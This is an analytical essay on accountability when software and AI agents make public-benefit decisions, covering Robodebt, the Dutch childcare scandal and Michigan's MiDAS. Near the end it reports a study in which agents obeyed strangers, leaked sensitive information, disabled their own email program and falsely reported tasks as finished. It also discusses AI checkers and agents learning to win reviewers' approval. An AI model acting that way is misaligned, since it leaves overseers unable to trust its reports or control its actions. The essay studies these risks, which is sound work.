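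An online game played for a few cents differs greatly from a benefits budget, but a similar problem could arise in an agency. An agency head who wants to save money could write a rule that refuses everyone with back pay, but she would have to sign it. If she instead tells a learning system to reduce spending, she might get the same refusals without asking for them, and the reviewer would see only individual cases that each look plausible. When officials decided the cases, some would have objected to such an instruction, as many of the paid participants did. An auditor who wants to know whether the agency acted honestly should therefore start with the system's goals and training data, which the reviewer probably never sees.

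### The nearest person

When the press reports a wrong refusal, the agency can point out that an official approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that official's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator controlled very little.

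One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on their errors. Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

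The pilots did make mistakes, and an operator in a crumple zone can still be at fault. On Thompson's test, negligent ignorance doesn't excuse the benefits official, so perhaps she should have told someone that she could not review a file in 63 seconds. But the manager who set the quota knew that too, and could have changed it. Green thinks policies on human oversight encourage this shift of blame by letting vendors and agencies pass accountability down to low-level staff.

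Recent experiments suggest that the public may accept this. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which people read about a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system doing the same work, and nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Participants then rated, on a 100-point scale, how responsible one human member was.

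In every study, they assigned more responsibility to a person who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another person. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points:

- In the first study, 302 people imagined themselves on a team that had discriminated against loan applicants. They rated their own responsibility at 47.8 if their partner was an AI and 40.8 if it was human, a small effect (d = 0.24, where d is the difference in standard deviations).
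- In the second, 602 people judged someone else. The gap was 14.2 points for irresponsible lending (d = 0.71) and 11.1 for a mere filing error (d = 0.60).
- The third and fourth studies, with 296 and 601 people, found gaps of 9 to 10 points, whether participants were judging themselves or others.

The researchers trace the effect to autonomy. Participants thought that the AI had less freedom to act otherwise, so they looked to the human. People even accepted more responsibility themselves when they could have blamed a machine. However, the researchers did not preregister the studies, which all used invented stories about bank loans. The studies also test a slightly different idea from Elish's. Participants believed that the person had more control than the AI, and in a genuine partnership they may have been right. Holding the person more responsible becomes unfair when that person had no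 more real control than the official with 400 files. A tribunal could find that out from the caseload, but newspaper readers might not ask about it.

The agency may still be held responsible, though. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human official. Participants assigned more responsibility to organisations that had developed the algorithm themselves than to those that had bought it. Agencies that noticed this would have another reason to buy software from suppliers, and refusals are often hardest to explain when the software was bought.

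### Whom citizens want to hear from

People may want a reviewer even if she catches few mistakes. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025), participants found government algorithms more acceptable when the process included an explanation, notice, a chance to be heard and human involvement. Accuracy mattered most when they judged efficiency.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked who should give an account and who should receive it. They told 978 people in China about a welfare office where software calculates a subsidy and staff confirm the amount. The account came from the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it, and went to political leaders, experts or ordinary citizens. Each participant rated three of the nine combinations for trust, fairness and acceptance on seven-point scales.

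Officials ranked highest as the ones giving the account, and the AI system ranked lowest. Among recipients, citizens ranked highest and experts lowest. This fits the idea that people want an answer from someone close to the decision, but the effects on trust were small. Trust was 0.15 standard deviations higher for officials than for developers, 0.09 higher for citizens than for political leaders, and only 0.03 higher for humans in general than for the AI system, which is too small to notice in practice.

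The story contained no mistake, and the researchers expect people to care more after something has gone wrong. They also suspect that Chinese participants distrust experts because many experts have ties to the government, so the ranking could differ elsewhere. All the participants said they had a basic understanding of AI, which may not be true of most people who claim benefits.

Even large effects would concern only perceived legitimacy. Participants in such experiments rate a description and cannot know whether it is true or what the official does in practice. If the woman's letter included the sentence "An official has reviewed your claim," she might find the refusal more acceptable. But the sentence would be true whether the official spent an hour on her file or 63 seconds, and adding it would not make the office itself any more legitimate.

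Popular approval also comes mostly from people the system has not harmed. A large majority could sincerely approve of software that wrongly rejects 4,000 people's claims for overdue wages, because hardly anyone else has such a claim, but those 4,000 would still be entitled to their money.

Reassurance could do harm if claimants who believe that a person has studied their file are less likely to appeal, because the agency would then learn of even fewer of its mistakes. None of these experiments tested whether this happens, but an agency that advertises its reviewers should check.

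Public opinion still matters. An agency that people distrust will have trouble getting honest information from them, and it is sensible for people to prefer explanations and hearings. But an agency can learn from a survey only what people would like, not whether they are getting it.

### Review that would be worth having

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these failures come from bad working conditions. Exhausted doctors make errors too, but that doesn't mean patients should do without doctors. If an agency gave its reviewers what they need and tested their work, they would do much more than just approve decisions.

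The agency should first set and publish a caseload limit based on how long a proper review takes (42 files a day in the earlier example). When claims rise, it would have to hire more people, review fewer cases or admit that it has stopped reviewing properly. Tech Policy Press suggests thresholds that trigger human review when a system's output falls outside an expected range. This would save time, but it would miss the woman's claim if the software treated her file as routine. The agency should therefore have officials review every refusal, or at least add a random selection to the cases that the software flags.

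Officials would also have to give reasons, both when they follow the software's recommendation and when they depart from it. If only departures need a reason, agreeing is always less work. The reasons should cite something in the file, such as the payslip that shows how many months the payment covered. Better still, the official could record her own view of the claim before she sees the recommendation, so that the tribunal can tell whether she formed her own judgement. Busy staff will be tempted to paste in the same paragraph each time, but an auditor can easily search for repeated text.

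Niu calls such deliberate obstacles "auditable friction" and wants organisations to log what evidence the system showed, what it left out, which options the reviewer had, and what happened when she disagreed. The log would help her as well as the public. If a committee later asks why she approved the refusal, she can show that her screen never displayed the payslip, and the committee can question whoever designed the screen.

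Random audits would then measure whether the review works. Each quarter, the agency could mix 20 test files with known errors into every official's real files. If an official caught the errors in ten, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, which is too imprecise for ranking staff. But 22 officials would produce 440 results, enough to estimate the whole office's success rate to within about five percentage points. At ten minutes a file, this would take about 73 hours, or just over ten working days for one official.

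Green's proposal for "institutional oversight" goes further and puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it asks of them. It could use the system only after the public had been able to examine this justification and a democratic body had approved it. Adding a reviewer would not justify using a tool that violates fundamental rights or suits the task badly. This is a stronger safeguard than a statute that only requires a person to be involved, and it is compatible with the case for good review, since anyone who thinks reviewers are effective should be willing to have them tested.

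With these measures in place, the official could properly answer for what she read and concluded, and the agency's managers would answer for her caseload and for what the software showed her. She would also come close to meeting Engin and colleagues' standard, because a reviewer who opens the file, obtains the payslip and reaches her own view before the refusal takes effect has nearly decided the claim herself.

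The reviewer has also done most of the work that the software was supposed to save. An agency could pay about 22 salaries to have its refusals reviewed this way, but it probably couldn't afford to do the same for every payment. For payments, it would have to rely on random checks and on whoever is accountable for the system.

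## Who answered when automated government went wrong

The benefits agency is invented, but Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan have used software to look for people they had supposedly overpaid. Each wrongly pursued tens of thousands of people. Courts, parliaments and investigators have since worked out much of what happened, including who knew about the faults and when.

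### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit shrinks as the earnings rise. The tax office has only the total an employer paid someone over a longer period, which may be the whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person couldn't explain the difference, the department treated it as undeclared income and demanded money back.

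Suppose a casual worker packs fruit for half the year and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. For the other 13 there is no work, so she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and truthfully reports no earnings. To keep the rates simple, suppose also that she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Robodebt's arithmetic would run:

- average earnings: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
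- benefit she supposedly should have lost: (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 a fortnight
- supposed overpayment: 450 × 13 = A$5,850
- with the scheme's 10% penalty: A$6,435

She owes nothing, because she claimed only in the fortnights when she had no income. The invented agency made a similar mistake when it treated one large payment as regular income, but in that case it was an oversight. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the royal commission that later investigated Robodebt, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

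The Department of Human Services matched tax records against benefit records before Robodebt. The royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that the department used to pick out about 20,000 files a year, mostly those with the largest discrepancies. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to give more exact pay records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the department's figure themselves, usually online, for years going back as far as 2010, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website.

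In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Even so, from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Its officers used to review that many files in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. Some of them probably owed money, though nobody knows how many. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food and others took their own lives.

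### What officials knew

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need legislation, and he agreed that they should develop it. The proposal that reached cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed.

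By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people being issued plainly wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had begun to ask whether the scheme was lawful. Senior officials falsely told him that the department had changed the plan to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April he reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years.

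Some people also appealed and won. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because an average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department should have appealed against these decisions or stopped averaging. Instead, it corrected the individual cases as the tribunal directed and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, so few outsiders could see the pattern.

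In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department that had requested the advice never had it finalised. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But they also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for an opinion. In September he advised that an average alone could not prove a debt, and in November the government stopped using averages in this way.

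### Who has paid for Robodebt

In June 2020 Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The government settled a class action that November, on the day the trial was due to begin. The terms required it to pay A$112 million in interest, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

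The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the settlement had not taken into account, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be A$3,800. Those who choose a fixed sum should receive it by March 2027, but payments based on individual assessments will not start until mid-2028. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reports that the agency took A$11,500 from a Melbourne mother's bank account without warning in 2017. Someone in her position could wait eleven years for a full assessment of the harm.

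Taxpayers are paying for Robodebt's total cost to the government, which The New Daily puts at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

The consequences for individuals have been lighter. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* reports that inquiries found 97 breaches of the public service's code of conduct by 12 current and former officials. Only the four still in the public service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. According to SBS News, the 12 officials included two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell (12 breaches) and Renée Leon (13 breaches).

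The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes the agency as saying that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction anyway. The agency reversed its decision and began investigating in April 2025. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled the other department while officials were preparing the cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four of corruption, including Campbell and Morrison.

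The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions the two had made during the investigation. Two parts of what Bovens calls accountability conflict here. A forum that can make people talk gets a fuller account, but the law may then prevent anyone from using what they said to punish them. The investigators also held their hearings in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* argues that they had more freedom to hold the hearings in public than they admitted.

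### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than in Robodebt, though the scandal is often listed among algorithmic failures. Dutch parents receive the benefit in advance, and the tax administration settles the amount after the year ends. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials checked the riskiest by hand. The model was trained on past files, and for some of that time it used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officials received no explanation of a high score, so they started with a suspicion and had to look for a reason.

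Much of the damage after that came from the law. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and the tax administration treated anyone who could not prove the full payment as entitled to nothing. If a mother received €10,000 towards a €12,000 bill but could document only €1,800 of the €2,000 she owed the nursery, she had to repay the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this interpretation until October 2019, when it decided that the law had always allowed a more proportionate approach.

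Officials also adopted harsh practices that required no algorithm. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency. The tax administration refused instalment plans to parents it judged, often on thin evidence, to have acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and many lost their savings or homes.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, wrote in a 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly towards the families from that childcare agency and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the memo, which became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of the families in August 2017, but the government began to give way only after two more years of questions from members of parliament and reporting by journalists.

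A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It blamed ministers, the tax administration, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the law. The government resigned the following month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and stayed in office until 2024. *Blind to People and the Law*, the report of a fuller parliamentary inquiry, warned in February 2024 that something similar could happen again.

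The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated only the use of personal data. In 2020 it found that the tax administration had unlawfully kept records of dual nationality and had discriminated by using nationality in the risk model and in fraud investigations. It imposed a fine of €2.75 million for these violations in 2021, and another of €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines came from public money, and neither directly helped the parents. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration.

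Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of the nearly 70,000 parents who applied, so these payments come to at least €1.2 billion before debt relief and further damages. Many parents were still waiting for someone to assess their actual losses.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. If a claimant's account of her work conflicted with an employer's, MiDAS sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she missed the deadline or picked an answer that MiDAS treated as an admission, it could find that she had committed fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

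Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that the finding was wrong in 93% of those the state had reviewed so far. The final figures are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had passed on to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 cases, or 70%.

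These figures measure wrongful accusations of fraud. The agency concluded that most of the people it cleared had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Because the agency was reviewing its own work, it might have understated its mistakes. But it reversed some findings only because an employer would not supply weekly wages, so a few of the reversals may have been real frauds.

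An earlier release, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement that the agency had reviewed that year. In 72% of the fraud findings it reversed, the agency had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a quarter and concluded that she was working in weeks when she had claimed to be unemployed. Federal officials later disallowed the practice. Australia was testing its own version of wage averaging around August 2015, when Michigan's automatic findings ended.

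Most of the accused never had a hearing. People resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, about 7% of the total, which is close to the 5% in the imaginary agency's figures. The state agency had a financial reason not to examine the cases more closely, because its fund for penalties and interest grew from about US$3 million in 2011 to US$155 million in 2016. The legislature took US$10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

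Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds Michigan had seized over a fraud finding that it later withdrew, brought a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in September 2015. The courts took seven years to decide whether he could sue. The state argued that he had missed a six-month deadline, which it said ran from the fraud finding. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the deadline ran from when the state took someone's property, which meant that two of the three named plaintiffs had met it. In 2022 the court ruled by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for US$20 million a few months later. The agency had already promised US$20.8 million in refunds.

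No senior official had to give a public account like the one Australian officials gave. The governor appointed new managers, and one of them, Michelle Beebe, said her approach was to "focus on the problems and fix them, not to place blame".

### The cases compared

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system decided | Spread annual pay over fortnights and treated the difference as a debt | Scored applications for risk; officials then applied an all-or-nothing rule | Treated conflicting records and missed or incriminating replies as fraud |
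| What people still did | Dealt with those who managed to object | Checked the files and ordered repayment | Nothing in 40,195 reviewed cases; investigated 22,589 |
| Number affected | About 381,000 people refunded | More than 40,000 parents recognised by 2025 | About 44,000 fraud findings reversed |
| Early warnings | Legal advice in 2014; press reports from December 2016 | Internal memo and Ombudsman's report in 2017 | Complaints and lawsuits by 2015 |
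| When the practice ended | November 2019 | From October 2019 | August 2015 for findings by computer alone |
| Forum that obtained an account | Royal commission, 2023 | Parliamentary committees, 2020 and 2024 | Mainly the agency's own review, 2016–17; the courts dealt with compensation |
| Consequences for individuals | Four officials sanctioned; two found corrupt, neither referred to prosecutors | Government resigned; no criminal investigation | New managers |

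### Whether the missing official caused the harm

Robodebt is probably the best evidence for involving a person in each decision. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's conclusion that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did". A compliance officer who rang the employer would have learned in five minutes that the fruit packer worked for half the year.

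The other two countries did have officials in the process, but their involvement helped much less than one might hope. Dutch officials made the decisions that ruined families. In Michigan, investigators were involved in more than a third of the reviewed cases, and nearly half of the fraud findings in those cases were overturned. The computer's own findings were overturned much more often, but the comparison isn't fair because the computer chose which cases to pass on. Even in Australia, staff ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015 and still relied on the tax figures when people didn't respond.

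Before 2015, an investigation protected Australians. The officer had to find out what the person had earned, and the department gave her the time and legal power to do it. An official told to divide by 26 will produce the same debts as the software. So these cases support requiring the conditions for worthwhile review more strongly than they support requiring a person to take part in the decision.

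Officials did protect people by working slowly, regardless of how good their judgement was. At 20,000 files a year, the department would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 discrepancies it planned to pursue for the first three tax years alone. Staff costs forced it to choose the cases where a debt was likely. Automation removed that limit before anyone had checked whether the other discrepancies were real debts. A government could impose a similar limit on software, for example by letting it send only a few thousand letters until somebody had investigated a random sample.

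### The people who knew

The evidence against a responsibility gap is much stronger, at least for Robodebt. Robodebt resembles the version of the woman's refusal in which an analyst knows about the fault and keeps quiet, but the people who kept quiet about Robodebt included senior public servants with legal advice in their files. We can judge an official who misleads an ombudsman without a new theory of blame for machines.

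The Dutch tax administration had Palmen's memo, and people had chosen to stop payments to whole groups of families. Fewer culprits appear in the public record in Michigan, but somebody approved a rule under which failing to respond could count as fraud. The danger of that rule was foreseeable, however the program applied it.

It is harder to say how much blame each person deserves, and a finding about corruption only partly settles the question. The investigators found that Campbell was not corrupt, but the public service inquiry found that she had breached the code 12 times. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison said that the investigation had cleared him of misleading cabinet. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the investigators blamed shortcomings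 in the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading. They may be right about his honesty, but a minister who has read in February that a plan needs new legislation ought to ask in March why it no longer does.

The total blame that all the forums have assigned looks small compared with 381,000 refunds. Thompson expected this of large organisations, and it would probably have been true of a badly run paper scheme too.

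Investigators could also trace these decisions because the systems were simple by present standards. Robodebt's central step was to divide one number by another, and the Dutch model was a modest statistical tool that only ranked files. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the royal commission described Robodebt as rigid business rules that stayed in place until a person changed them. The commission warned that more sophisticated AI could do greater harm and make it harder to find where the failure arose.

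### Answers that came late

In Australia and the Netherlands, accountability largely worked but took too long. Bodies with real powers questioned ministers and senior officials in public, established what had happened and secured compensation. Accountability fell further short in Michigan, where the courts spent years deciding whether anyone could sue, and the settlement ended the case before a trial could establish who was at fault.

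Slow courts were only part of the reason for the delay. Robodebt's victims had an individual remedy, one of the conditions that defenders of system-level accountability set, and tribunal members correctly rejected income averaging in individual cases. But no one outside the department was comparing the judgments, and officials inside it had reasons to treat each case separately. The Ombudsman was supposed to look at the whole system, but he depended on the department for his evidence. Parliament was little more effective. A Senate committee's final report, Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022), has a section on the deliberate withholding of information and calls for a royal commission, but one followed only after the government lost an election.

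So the people who ran the system largely controlled what its overseers could learn, and accurate software would not have changed that. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty on public servants to help the Ombudsman's investigations, publication of tribunal decisions that matter for policy, and a body empowered to audit automated systems. It also recommended new powers to discipline former officials. These proposals are more useful than requiring another signature on each debt notice, because they would let overseers see a pattern of failures before an agency admits to it.

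Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped to prompt the 2018 legal advice, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural sources of the danger. The royal commission pointed to one of these sources, politicians' habit of treating people on benefits as probable cheats. This attitude can put an agency under pressure to find fraud, and the agency then has little reason to doubt a program that seems to find a lot of it.

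These are also three of the best-known failures, so they can't show how often automated government goes wrong, or whether it does so more often than human officials do. They probably make accountability look more dependable than it is. Each case reached a forum because journalists, lawyers and a few stubborn politicians kept asking questions for years, and there will be no inquiry if the people a system wrongs pay and say nothing.

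## Whether AI agents that choose their own means change the answer

Investigators could trace Robodebt's false debts to the people who had approved income averaging, because somebody had written that step down. If an operator gives an AI agent only a goal, such as settling claims quickly and correctly, the agent may take steps that aren't in any written instructions. It may also hand work to other agents or check the work they do.

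When an agent chooses its own means, harm can come from a pattern of small steps that each look sensible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines. But by the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would never have agreed to this pattern.

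An agent at the benefits office might similarly close more claims by giving people only three days to send a payslip. No official chose that deadline, and it would mostly hurt people who rarely check their email. An official who approved every step could prevent this, but then the office would gain little from using an agent. If she only checked the monthly totals, some people would already have missed their rent by the time she saw them.

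### Plans and systems in use

A 2025 white paper on the "Agentic State", quoted by Staunæs in *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm*, predicts that agents will "eat the core functions of government" and compares the change to the invention of the bureaucratic state in the nineteenth century. In a speech the same year, Ukraine's digital minister described moving from a digital state to an agentic one, in which agents would help make decisions. The forecast, the speech and the ministerial title of Albania's Diella are not evidence that an agent has settled anyone's claim.

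Finnish and German law also limit what agents may do. Finland requires decision rules to be written beforehand, which excludes an agent that works out its own approach to each claim. Germany generally leaves discretion to officials. But these limits apply to decisions, so an agent could still gather evidence and draft a letter for an official to sign.

Outsiders would struggle to count the AI agents in use, since few of the government agencies that Australia's privacy regulator examined disclosed even that they automated decisions. It is therefore much easier to document governments' hopes for AI agents than their current use of them.

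### One machine checking another

Nobody can read every step an agent takes, so an agency may want a second AI to check the first. Engin and colleagues argue that this wouldn't make the first one accountable, because the chain of authorisation would get longer but still not end in a person. Adding more AI reviewers wouldn't solve this, because it would leave open who answers for the last one's review.

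The extra checks may well make decisions more accurate. Suppose the benefits agent gets 20,000 of a million decisions wrong, including 4,000 because it counts overdue wages as regular income. Each checking agent catches 90% of the other mistakes that reach it, but misses all 4,000 about overdue wages because it uses the same bank records as the first agent.

| Checking agents | Overdue-wages mistakes left | Other mistakes left | Total |
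|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| One | 4,000 | 1,600 | 5,600 |
| Two | 4,000 | 160 | 4,160 |

The error rate improves from 2% to about 0.4%. But the refused woman is still among the 4,000, and a tribunal still has nobody to question about her file.

The regress starts only if each checker must supply the authority that the previous system lacked. A checker can instead inform a person who already has authority. Suppose the second system shows the head of the agency that refusals based on one large credit have tripled since May. She can stop those refusals, order an investigation and explain herself to parliament, so the checker itself doesn't need to be accountable. Engin and colleagues accept this use of machines. They want software to monitor decisions continuously and flag what needs attention, while human institutions make the judgements about accountability.

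The regress argument is therefore a good reason not to let AI review replace a forum, but it doesn't count against using AI to inform one. Chains of human checkers also have to stop somewhere, and in a democracy they usually stop with parliament and the voters. To be useful, a checker should draw on evidence that the first system lacked, such as payroll records, and someone other than the supplier should choose what it looks for. The agency's head also needs to see some of the files herself, or she will depend on the checker's summaries much as the Tang emperors depended on their eunuchs. Engin and colleagues would still find this insufficient for decisions inside the non-delegable core, where they require a person to take part in deciding.

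### A claimed proof of impossibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a more ambitious claim. In this preprint from April 2026, they say they have proved that once agents are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among the people and agents involved can be legitimate, and that extra audits cannot help unless they reduce the agents' autonomy. They consider people and agents who influence one another in a loop, and they require any division of responsibility for an outcome to satisfy four axioms:

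- **Attributability.** A participant can have a share only if its own action affected how likely the outcome was.
- **Foreseeability.** A participant's share cannot exceed the probability it could have given to the outcome, based on its own action and what it knew.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one participant's share must reach some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to exactly 1.

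In the theorem, an agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and the second is the share of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer from her own. An agent that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has an autonomy of 0.72. The theorem uses the lowest autonomy among the agents in loops that contain both people and agents. If the smallest such loop has n participants, the threshold is 1 − 1/n.

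The proof uses an outcome that only members of the loop can affect, so only they can have shares under the first axiom. To predict the outcome, each member has to predict an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden. According to the proof, if the lowest autonomy is A, nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A, so the second axiom limits each share to 1 − A. The n shares therefore total at most n × (1 − A). Above the threshold this is less than 1, which contradicts completeness. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

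Suppose one agent settles benefits claims, a second checks them, and an official reviews the results and sends corrections to the first agent, which adapts to them. This loop has three participants, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

| Participants in the loop | Lowest autonomy | Largest possible share each | Largest possible total | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | None |
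| 3 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 2.80 | None |

Without feedback from people to agents, there is no such loop, and the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the agents are. In one of the paper's examples, 20 elected officials and staff review the output of four AI systems before acting on it. The paper concludes that the impossibility result doesn't apply to this arrangement.

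The proof has a gap because its final limit on foresight leaves out a term, included in an appendix, for how common the outcome is anyway. If the agency refuses half of all claims, an official who knows nothing about the agents can still give a refusal a probability of 0.5. Three such participants could have shares totalling 1.5, which would remove the contradiction.

Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. If three human officials can each foresee a mistake with a probability of 0.02, their shares can total no more than 0.06. The axioms would then leave most of the responsibility unassigned, even in an office with no software. The authors tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. But they calculated the unassigned responsibility with the theorem's own formula, and they acknowledge that the tests show only that the model is internally consistent.

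Even a repaired proof would depend on axioms that someone who studies accountability can reject. Foreseeability matters to blame, but it doesn't normally cap a person's share of it. A man who drives through a village at twice the speed limit may have a one in a thousand chance of killing someone. If he does, nobody would say that he bears at most a thousandth of the responsibility. Thompson's test requires only that errors of that kind were probable enough that a person should have guarded against them.

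Completeness, the requirement that shares of responsibility add up to 1, is no more compelling. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* denies that holding one person more responsible leaves less responsibility for everyone else. The person who deploys an agent and the company that supplies it can each owe a full explanation of the same harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of completeness, but that doctrine counts against it, because a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole loss.

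The axioms also allow software to receive a share of responsibility, even though it cannot answer to a forum. As the last row of the table shows, they would let an agency avoid the impossibility result by adding seven more participants to the loop, although this would make Thompson's problem of many hands worse.

Bovens's definition doesn't require shares. A forum can treat the whole agency as one actor and question its head, even if she never took part in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if it is enough that the group as a whole helped cause the outcome. They associate this idea with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, but Western courts also hold companies and public bodies to account as groups.

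The paper usefully suggests that agents should not observe and adapt to reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. If the benefits agent learned which explanations an official accepts, it might become better at getting her approval without becoming better at deciding claims, and a tribunal would find it harder to work out who had influenced whom.

### Agents at work in a laboratory

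In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied how real agents behave around people and one another. In early 2026 they set up six agents based on the language models Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service, lasting memory and extensive control over their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks, and many tried to make them fail.

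The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and spread unsafe practices to other agents. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret had been deleted. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task, but the state of the computer did not match their reports.

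These failures affect different parts of accountability. If a stranger can give the benefits agent orders, it may do things in the agency's name that no one there authorised. If it falsely reports that it contacted an employer, the head of the agency may repeat that falsehood to a tribunal. The agents in the study could also edit their own memory and operating instructions, so an agency would need a separate log that its agents cannot change.

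The researchers were looking for failures, and one example was enough to show that a failure was possible, so the study doesn't measure how often failures happen. The researchers also gave the agents far more freedom than a sensible benefits office would. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help forge an email. People started most of what the agents did, and the agents often asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act on their own.

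### Supervision before and after

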